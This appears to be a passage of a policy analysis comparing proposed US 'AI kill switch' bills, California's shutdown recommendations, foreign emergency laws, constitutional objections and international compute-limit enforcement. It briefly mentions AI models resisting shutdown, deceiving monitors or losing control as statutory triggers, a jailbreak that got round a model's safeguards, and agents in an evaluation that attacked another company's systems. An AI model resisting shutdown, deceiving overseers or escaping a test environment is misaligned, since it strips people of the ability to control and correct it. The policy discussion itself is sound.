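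An order could last 135 days before its first renewal. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months, but they would not vote. The order would lapse unless the secretary who issued it renewed it. Requiring a fresh finding has some value because the secretary would have to review the evidence again, but an official who has publicly called a model catastrophic may be reluctant to find otherwise three months later.

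H.R. 9925 would also delay most court review until the secretary issued a final order. Before then, judges could hear only a claim that section 8, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could end before any court had considered whether the evidence supported it. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to act quickly, but it could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

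H.R. 9925 limits the use of other powers much more strictly than H.R. 9917 does. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A company could sue immediately if officials used an export rule for that purpose. H.R. 9917 has no such clause, so an official who found its triggers or procedures inconvenient could send an is-informed letter instead. Officials might still avoid section 8 by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies. The clause also would not stop them from compelling a developer to supply a model.

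Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Also in September, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would keep stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She had not published new bill text by 26 November, so section 8 may still change.

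### California's recommendations

On 16 November California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom had convened outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich to advise on them.

Under a California proposal, state officials could order a company to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order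 once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a somewhat narrower power, for when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

California's version would give companies earlier access to a court than section 8 would. But a duty to withdraw an order when the danger has passed is weaker than an expiry date, because officials can continue to believe the danger remains.

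The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to decide whether to sign them.

Federal law could also interfere. As introduced, H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not list emergency shutdowns among the barred subjects. California might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the reporting that would help officials decide when to use it. Trahan's revision would largely avoid this problem.

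### Emergency powers outside AI

The "internet kill switch" bill of 2010 came closer to Ackerman's design than either AI bill does. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures, using the least disruptive means feasible. The measures would have lasted 30 days at a time, and in the version a Senate committee approved, the president would have needed Congress's agreement to extend them beyond 120 days.

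Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has the strictest confirmation rule. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, including ones to confiscate or destroy property. They must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

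Australia added Part 3A to its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act in 2021. If a serious incident threatens critical infrastructure and no other regulatory system can deal with it, the home affairs minister can authorise an order to the company responsible for the infrastructure. If the prime minister and the defence minister agree, government specialists can also enter the company's systems and act themselves. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another.

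Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

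| | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Confirmation | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Resisted shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security secretary | None | None; report to Congress | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| H.R. 9925 | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90 at a time | New finding by the same secretary | After a final order, apart from some constitutional claims |
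| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of lost control | State officials | Until the imminent danger passes | None reported | Immediate; court can suspend the order |
| US bill of 2010 | Actual or imminent cyberattack on critical infrastructure | President | 30 days, renewable | Congress, after 120 days | None for the government's list of covered systems |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Threat of serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Ministers | 30 days | Both Houses, within 7 days of receiving the regulations | Ordinary courts, including human rights claims |
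| Australia, Part 3A | Serious incident that other regulation cannot handle | Home affairs minister | 20 days, renewable | None; report to a parliamentary committee | Limited; the main judicial review statute does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | None | None | EU courts |

Of these powers, only the British act and the 2010 bill involve a vote of the legislature, and these two also reach furthest beyond a single company. This makes sense, because a broad measure affects more people and is harder for any one of them to challenge in court. It suggests that a vote is more important for a national halt to AI training than for an order to withdraw one model.

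Britain's experience also shows the value of an exclusivity clause, because officials who have a choice of powers will often prefer the one with the weaker check. During the covid pandemic, ministers imposed lockdowns mainly under public health law, which let some restrictions run for weeks before Parliament voted. They did not use the Civil Contingencies Act, which has a stronger check.

### Testing the two bills on the 2026 cases

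Lieu presents the June order as evidence for his bill. He argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill's sponsors cited both the June case and the Hugging Face break-in when they announced it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

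H.R. 9917 probably would not have authorised the June order, because weak safeguards are not one of its four triggers. A person had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody reported that the model had resisted a shutdown, deceived its monitors or caused large losses. A jailbroken model is following a user's instructions, which seems very different from a loss of control. Officials might still have argued that a model helping to build a cyber weapon was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but Anthropic could have replied that a tester found the flaw, so the structured-testing exclusion applied.

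The revenue test is also ambiguous. If the $500 million has to come from the model in question, no model could qualify in the calendar year of its release, since it earned nothing the year before. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models, but they should make that clear.

H.R. 9925 fits the June facts better, because a catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. But accounts of the jailbreak conflict, and if it exposed only minor vulnerabilities, as Anthropic maintained, the risk would fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws, but this might not have helped it much, because the exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only to information available from sources other than AI models of this kind. The secretary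 could probably have issued a provisional order, but he would have had to identify the danger, state what would end the order, and defend his evidence at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one.

H.R. 9917's testing exclusion is the main obstacle to applying the bill to the Hugging Face break-in, but it may not be decisive. OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attack computer systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the agents left that environment when they attacked another company. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that it had not offered the model to third parties. A court might accept either reading, and officials would have to act before it ruled.

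H.R. 9925 clearly covers unreleased models, and the break-in fits its category of unsupervised cyberattacks well. But an intrusion into one company's systems is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage, so the secretary would have had to show that the same agents presented a risk of much greater harm. Officials would at least have heard about the break-in quickly, since a developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours.

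Neither bill clearly authorises an order in both of the cases that prompted Congress to act. Legislators could fix these gaps by defining structured testing and covering serious failures of safeguards. They are less likely to anticipate the next case, so they have reason to put more effort into the procedure that follows an order than into perfecting the list of conditions that trigger one.

### Developers' calls for a statute

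Some AI executives have called for this kind of government power. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessments. H.R. 9917 would not allow that, because it requires an incident and applies to systems that a company already offers to others.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is closer to Amodei's proposal. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent reviewers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. However, the secretary could also act without an outside assessment, and could issue a provisional order even if the department had not completed its own technical assessment.

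A developer might want such a law because Anthropic lost two models on a Friday evening without a hearing, and a statute with notice, deadlines and a burden of proof would have put it in a stronger position. But supporting a statutory power is different from supporting a particular bill. The backers of H.R. 9917 named by Asianet Newsable are all AI safety groups, not developers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

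President Trump is suspicious of the companies' motives. WLRN reported that after Amodei called in September for slower development, and the heads of three rival companies agreed, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The executives may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, or they may be worried enough to accept that risk.

### Vague triggers and political use

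Vague triggers would make it easier to use these powers for political purposes. Under H.R. 9917, a loss of control occurs when a system pursues an unintended goal, for example by acting against instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. Today's models often do things their developers did not intend, so an official who wanted to find an incident in a widely used product might well find one. The proportionality requirement would limit the response but would not stop the official from opening the case.

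Numerical triggers are clearer, but a threshold of ten deaths lets officials act only after people have died. The FRONTIER Act avoids that by relying on predictions, which are easy to exaggerate. It sets no minimum probability, so one secretary might consider a small chance of killing thousands of people a "material" risk and another might not.

There is a real risk of political use because the president can fire both the Homeland Security and commerce secretaries. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and a commerce secretary could use a provisional order to do the same to another company. The secretary would not have to publish the order, because only final orders must be published. The company might also have to wait up to 45 days to argue retaliation in court, because the exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 and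 to the secretary's authority, but may not cover the misuse of a valid power. During that time, the company might agree to whatever the secretary wanted. Judges might still hear the case sooner, since they tend to read such limits narrowly when constitutional rights are at stake.

A confirmation vote would help here, particularly when the president's party controls only one chamber. Congress could fairly easily amend section 8 so that a provisional order lapses on day 45 unless both chambers have approved it. The secretary would still have his 45 days, but he would know from the start that he had to persuade members of Congress, who do not work for the president. Members would also have to avoid passing a bill of attainder.

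Members would need help judging the evidence. In November more than two dozen joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, but it will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, so it is not a substitute for the expert staff that O'Keefe proposed.

Gridlock is a more serious difficulty, since a dangerous model could return to the market just because Congress had not voted. The British act partly deals with this by requiring Parliament to come back if it is not due to meet within five days. Congress could guarantee a vote in each chamber before day 45 that no committee or filibuster could block. A model would then return only if a majority in at least one chamber had declined to keep it off the market, and voters would know how each member had voted.

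## The case that rights bar some orders whoever approves them

Some civil-liberties lawyers and libertarians think certain orders to AI developers would be wrong even if Congress voted for them. Justice Jackson, whose *Youngstown* opinion gave Congress a large role in emergencies, had written nine years earlier that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections." He was writing for the Supreme Court in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag.

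American developers can look for such limits in the First and Fifth Amendments. The First Amendment's protection of speech can forbid an order outright. The Fifth Amendment's takings clause usually only requires the government to pay for property it takes, and its due process clause requires officials to give a company a fair chance to respond.

### Code as speech

The argument that software can be speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to export it. The Commerce Department, which later took over most of the rules, treated posting such code on the internet as exporting it.

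In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) ruled for Bernstein, writing for two of the three judges on an appeals panel. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection as speech just because it can also control a computer. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint on speech. Courts rarely accept a prior restraint unless it lasts for a short, fixed time, a judge reviews it promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The export rules set no firm final deadline and allowed no judicial review of a refusal.

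The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic also imposed an export licence requirement, but *Bernstein* would probably not have helped the company much. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The ruling is also not a binding precedent, because the full appeals court withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a new decision.

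Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. He taught encryption in a course on computer law and worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to it, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that people usually export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". In 2000 a different appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also told judges assessing the government's reasons for regulating code to consider what the code can do. That gives officials a good argument for restricting a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

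### Whether forced retraining compels speech

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish something the government was restricting. An order to retrain a model raises a different question, because officials would be telling a developer which values to build into its product.

FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the company expresses its values through Claude's training and safeguards. In its view, the government cannot make a developer run a model without safeguards, just as it cannot make a newspaper print particular articles.

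Özden (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, which he wrote as a law student at Cornell. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because each custom site would express a message she rejected. Anthropic's staff write a long document setting out the values they want Claude to have, and they make many judgments while training Claude on it, such as whether Claude refuses too many requests. Özden thinks an order to rewrite that document and retrain Claude would compel speech in the same way.

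His argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. He points out that if the Constitution protected only the answers, the Pentagon might be able to order Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the weights, so that the Pentagon could run the model itself.

However, the two sides in *303 Creative* had agreed that the websites were expressive. The government has not agreed that AI models are, and no court has settled the question. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, but did not rule on its separate claim of viewpoint discrimination. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some online platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts, though Rozenshtein notes that several justices were sceptical about how far this goes. Justice Barrett wondered whether a human is still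 making an expressive choice when a company leaves the selection to an AI system.

The government's best reply is that it wants a working tool and does not care what the tool expresses. FIRE itself gives the example of Claude picking targets from intelligence reports, choosing weapons and launching missiles without human involvement. Observers would not take such a strike as a statement of Anthropic's opinions. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. The Court added that Congress could have required access directly, because admitting recruiters did not make a school endorse them.

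This reply is convincing if the Pentagon only wants Anthropic to delete two contract terms, since supplying the same model on new terms resembles a law school admitting military recruiters. It is less convincing if the Pentagon wants the model retrained, because Anthropic's staff would have to write down values they reject and teach them to the model.

Even if training is speech, the developer might lose. FIRE cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as a national security case in which the Supreme Court refused to relax its standard for restrictions on speech. But the speakers lost, and the Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice. A 2023 decision also let the Justice Department censor Twitter's report on how many national security demands the company had received. EFF, a digital-rights group that joined FIRE's brief, criticised that decision.

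Compulsion is clearly more exposed to a free-speech challenge than restraint. Özden compares two imaginary laws to show why. One forbids civilian robots to kill people, and a manufacturer can comply with a hardware lock or a software filter without changing the model's training. The other forbids anyone to train a civilian AI to kill people. It regulates the values a developer teaches, and Özden thinks it should face a much stricter test. He groups compute thresholds and export controls with the first law. An order to withdraw a model because it helps hackers probably belongs there too, but an order to withdraw one because it criticises the president would not.

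Özden also gives the best example of an order that would be wrong whoever approved it, an imagined "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the current administration's policies. If training counts as speech, passing that law in Congress would not make it constitutional.

### When the government has to pay

The takings clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Two Supreme Court cases about wartime seizures suggest what an AI developer could claim.

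In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the government owed the company for any lasting loss of customers as well as rent for the building and machines, because it had taken over the whole business and left the company no way to keep its customers.

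In 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and kept company managers running them as its agents. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld an award of $2,241.26 to one company for losses caused by a wage increase during the seizure. The decision means that the government cannot avoid paying compensation just by leaving the old managers in charge.

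If officials took over an AI company's data centres for military work, the company could cite *Kimball* to support a claim for customers who had left for a rival. The compensation owed for copying a model's weights is less clear, because the company would still have its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court treated trade secrets as property because their value depends on competitors not having them. The government might therefore owe little more than a licence fee if its copy stayed inside the Pentagon, but a copy that reached a competitor could destroy much of the weights' value.

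A forced shutdown is much less likely to be a taking. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more essential work, and the order lasted nearly three years. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners no compensation, because it had not occupied or used the mines. The withdrawal of two models for 18 days was far milder. Officials could also argue that nobody has a property right to endanger the public.

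Compulsion is therefore also more open to challenge on property grounds, but the government can answer that challenge by paying compensation. Courts rarely stop a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The takings clause is thus a weak basis for the view that some orders are wrong in principle, since it only requires the government to pay for them. It may also give nothing to a company that loses its customers because of a mistaken shutdown order. Congress could choose to compensate companies for such mistakes, as Ackerman proposed for detainees.

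### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In a due process case, judges weigh the importance of what a company stands to lose, the risk that officials have made a mistake, and the burden a fairer procedure would place on the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and held that the company had a protected interest, because the government had both labelled it an adversary and ended its right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had used similar reasoning about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

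Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, too late to correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic can change a deployed model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use.

Companies are also entitled to reasons for an order against them. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence, and let it respond, before the president ordered it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. A developer ordered to shut down could demand the same, but it might never see the classified evidence, which could be the most important part.

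Orders that restrain a company are more open to challenge on procedural grounds than orders that compel it to act, because officials often impose restraints without warning, as they did with the letter of 12 June. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, by contrast, followed months of negotiation. But if officials did compel a company without a hearing, they would usually find it harder to explain why they could not wait than if they had restrained it.

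The government's best reply is that some dangers are too urgent to wait for a hearing. Lin accepted that principle but found no emergency in Anthropic's case. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close a dangerous mine immediately because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge because the secretary could reject a company's request for reconsideration by not answering it.

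Congress can meet most due process objections by writing a fair procedure into the statute. A general rule may not need one, because courts do not require legislators to hear each affected company before passing a law. A moratorium on all large training runs could therefore raise fewer due process problems than an order against one model.

### Whether Congress should create a shutdown power at all

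The Constitution would probably allow many shutdown orders, so some libertarians argue on policy grounds that Congress should not authorise them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the Kill Switch bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill immediately to stop a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" that they would use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

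Thierer compares AI with commercial drones, for which the United States required years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is a better argument against licensing than against the Kill Switch bill, because drone operators needed permission before they could fly, whereas the bill would let companies run their models until something went wrong.

His warning about misuse is stronger, partly because officials can misuse a power without issuing an order. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had a strong incentive not to complain about export controls, because they were at the regulators' mercy. An AI company would have the same incentive if one official could shut down its main product, and if it stayed quiet for that reason, a court would have no order to review. In Anthropic's case, a government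 lawyer would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Pentagon's threats on similar grounds. It argued that a promise not to abuse Anthropic's technology was not enough, and that other countries might copy the tactic and make demands of American companies. The Cato author had also criticised President Biden for using the Defense Production Act on AI, although he had only required companies to report on matters such as training and safety tests.

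Critics also fear that a shutdown power would make computer systems harder to defend. Opponents of the 2010 internet "kill switch" bill worried that it would create a single point of failure. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes a similar claim in its title. An attacker who gained control of the switch or tricked officials into using it could remove a model that hospitals and power companies relied on for security. Cybersecurity researchers made a similar complaint about the June ban.

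The seriousness of this danger depends on how the switch is designed. A switch that officials could operate remotely would be an obvious target. Under the Kill Switch bill, the company would shut down its own system, which a careful company needs some way to do even without a law. Officials could still order the wrong model withdrawn.

Supporters of a statute reply that officials who lack a suitable power will use an unsuitable one. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with an act that Rozenshtein describes as written for steel mills and tank factories, and Lutnick used an export rule. Congress had not given either man the power to shut down AI models, but that did little to protect Anthropic.

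That is a good answer to Thierer only if the new power replaces the old ones. The FRONTIER Act's new power would replace them for imminent catastrophic risks, but the Kill Switch bill's would not.

Libertarians could instead ask Congress to narrow the old statutes. They get regular chances with the Defense Production Act, which expires unless Congress renews it. Export controls would be harder to narrow, because many legislators want to keep advanced technology from China. And if a model were already causing serious damage, a president would probably order a shutdown whether or not a statute allowed it.

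The case for denying officials a power is much stronger for ordering retraining than for ordering a shutdown, because officials cannot contain a dangerous model by switching suppliers. Congress could reasonably forbid officials to order retraining and still give them a narrow power to order a shutdown.

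## The case for international approval before enforcing compute limits abroad

In 2020 the Supreme Court held, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a foreign developer outside the United States generally cannot claim the constitutional protections that an American developer can. Congress could make an American raid on a foreign data centre lawful under US law, but the host country would have had no say. Supporters of international approval think other governments should have to agree before one state enforces compute limits on another state's developers.

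The argument for international approval applies to measures that a state takes inside another country without that country's consent, such as sabotage, seizure or an air strike, and to sanctions that every country has to apply. Its supporters do not usually object to all pressure, and a state can normally refuse to sell its own chips without asking anyone.

### The dangers of enforcing alone

A state that acts alone has to decide for itself whether another state has broken the limit, which is hard to judge from outside. Monitors would probably need some combination of cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building to be reasonably sure what a data centre is doing, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute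 (MIRI). A government without such monitoring has to guess, and it may have its own reasons to assume a violation.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can go wrong when governments act on their own assessment of a threat. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own investigators eventually agreed with him. Neutral inspectors can be wrong too, and the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, but in 2003 it was right about a question that the US government got badly wrong.

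The enforcing state may also be protecting its lead. MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models, including some trained with four or five times that much compute. If one state imposed that rule on others, it would keep its best models while its rivals could not train better ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States, and a one-sided limit could make that gap permanent. The danger from AI might be real, but other governments would have good reason to doubt the enforcing state's motive. An international body could also send inspectors to the leading state's data centres.

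Most governments have had little part in writing rules for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. All seven members of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, had joined every one of these efforts, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. If G7 members enforced a compute limit on all other countries, including China, they would be imposing a rule that many of those countries had never agreed to.

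Finally, the target can retaliate. If the United States claims a right to destroy any data centre it considers dangerous, China can claim the same right over a data centre in Texas. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Even a weaker target can make later enforcement harder. After Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles in reply and suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium. A state whose data centre was attacked could likewise expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips.

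These reasons support different rules. The worry about facts supports requiring an independent finding of breach, which a state could obtain while still deciding its own response. The worries about motive and retaliation support requiring approval of the response itself, especially when it is violent or the target is a major power.

### From an inspection to the Security Council

The usual model for an international AI agency is the IAEA, which states founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. A case against a state can pass through six steps:

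1. *Inspection.* Inspectors visit the sites a state has declared. They use cameras, seals and samples to check its account of its nuclear material, and can ask to see other places if they suspect it has hidden something.
2. *Report.* The inspectors report a suspected breach to the agency's director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors.
3. *Finding.* The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and calls on it to correct the breach. A simple majority of those voting is enough, and no member has a veto.
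4. *Referral.* The Board reports the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
5. *Sanctions.* The Security Council can order sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter.
6. *Force.* As a last resort, it can authorise military action under Article 42.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency's General Conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The agency can withdraw its technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions or use force. The Board therefore judges whether a state has broken the rules, while a separate body decides whether to impose sanctions or use force. For AI, inspectors might check chip records and rerun declared computations,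 and a board would then decide whether a state had let a developer exceed the compute limit.

North Korea was the first test of this process. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's plutonium declaration did not match their samples. The agency used American satellite images to identify two suspicious sites and asked in February 1993 to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which merely called on it to comply, with China abstaining.

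North Korea suspended its withdrawal and negotiated, but it left the treaty in January 2003, and the Board referred it again the next month. The Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, thirteen years after the inspectors' correct finding and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

Referral to the UN Security Council worked better with Iran, at least for a while. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's Board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December and later tightened them. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own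 sanctions, although IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. Iran then began to break the limits.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors again found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States joined nine days later, both without asking the Security Council for permission.

The Security Council did not authorise force over North Korea's or Iran's nuclear programme, so these precedents support inspections and sanctions better than they support force. The International Atomic Energy Agency established facts that outsiders could trust, and sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement, though they failed with North Korea. An AI agency would probably have less time to work with. It would also face a harder political problem, because the United States and China, unlike North Korea and Iran, can veto Council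 action.

### Who would enforce three proposed agreements

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers an early draft of a complete treaty that would ban AI systems developed with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. The treaty depends on governments coercing their own developers. Each government would have to test emergency plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing access to a model.

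Miotti's text provides much less for dealing with a government that refuses. Article V leaves each state to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and Article VI only requires states to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency. States would report suspected dangerous systems to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The articles contain no voting rule for enforcement and no list of penalties. Until the agency existed, a state could bring an accusation to the Council with only its own evidence.

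*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that relies more on hardware than on decisions to punish. In one version, called offline licensing, each chip can do a fixed amount of calculation before it needs a new licence. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could refuse to renew one if, for instance, somebody had moved the chip to a prohibited country. The chip would then stop or slow down severely, without anyone having to raid a building.

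Other enforcement would come mainly from national governments. Export-control agencies would refuse to license chip sales to violators, customs officers would seize undeclared chips, and governments would coordinate sanctions. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the international body tracking chips might have no formal power over states. It could warn that something looked wrong, and governments and suppliers would decide how to respond.

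They suggest that an oversight council under the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the UN could set the export rules, but they do not specify how its members would vote on a suspected breach. The choice of host matters because a UN council could include China, whereas a G7 council would let a group of leading states restrict their main rival. Licensing raises the same difficulty, because whoever issues the licences can shut down data centres in other countries. Companies could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but skilled attackers could bypass it, and tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop.

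MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much more specific. It would give control to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so each country could block the other. The two could later admit more members. A technical body under a director general would do the daily work.

A state that suspected another of a breach would first complain to it, and the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to twenty such visits a year. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective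 Actions".

Under Article XII of the draft agreement in Scher and colleagues' paper, a single state may take Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, without the Council's recommendation. The state needs credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Enforcement sounds more collective in the paper's main text, which describes coalition members using "agreed-upon enforcement mechanisms".

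A state might not need evidence that a developer is trying to create superintelligence, because Article II presumes this of anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation. The state could therefore attack on credible evidence of an oversized training run, even if the developer had a harmless purpose.

The acting state would have to publish its reasons, its target and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards. But if that review requires consensus, as the draft's general rule suggests, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The review would then restrain smaller states much more than the two most likely to act. Negotiators could improve it by barring Council members from voting on their own cases.

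| | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Pause button (2025) | MIRI draft (2025) |
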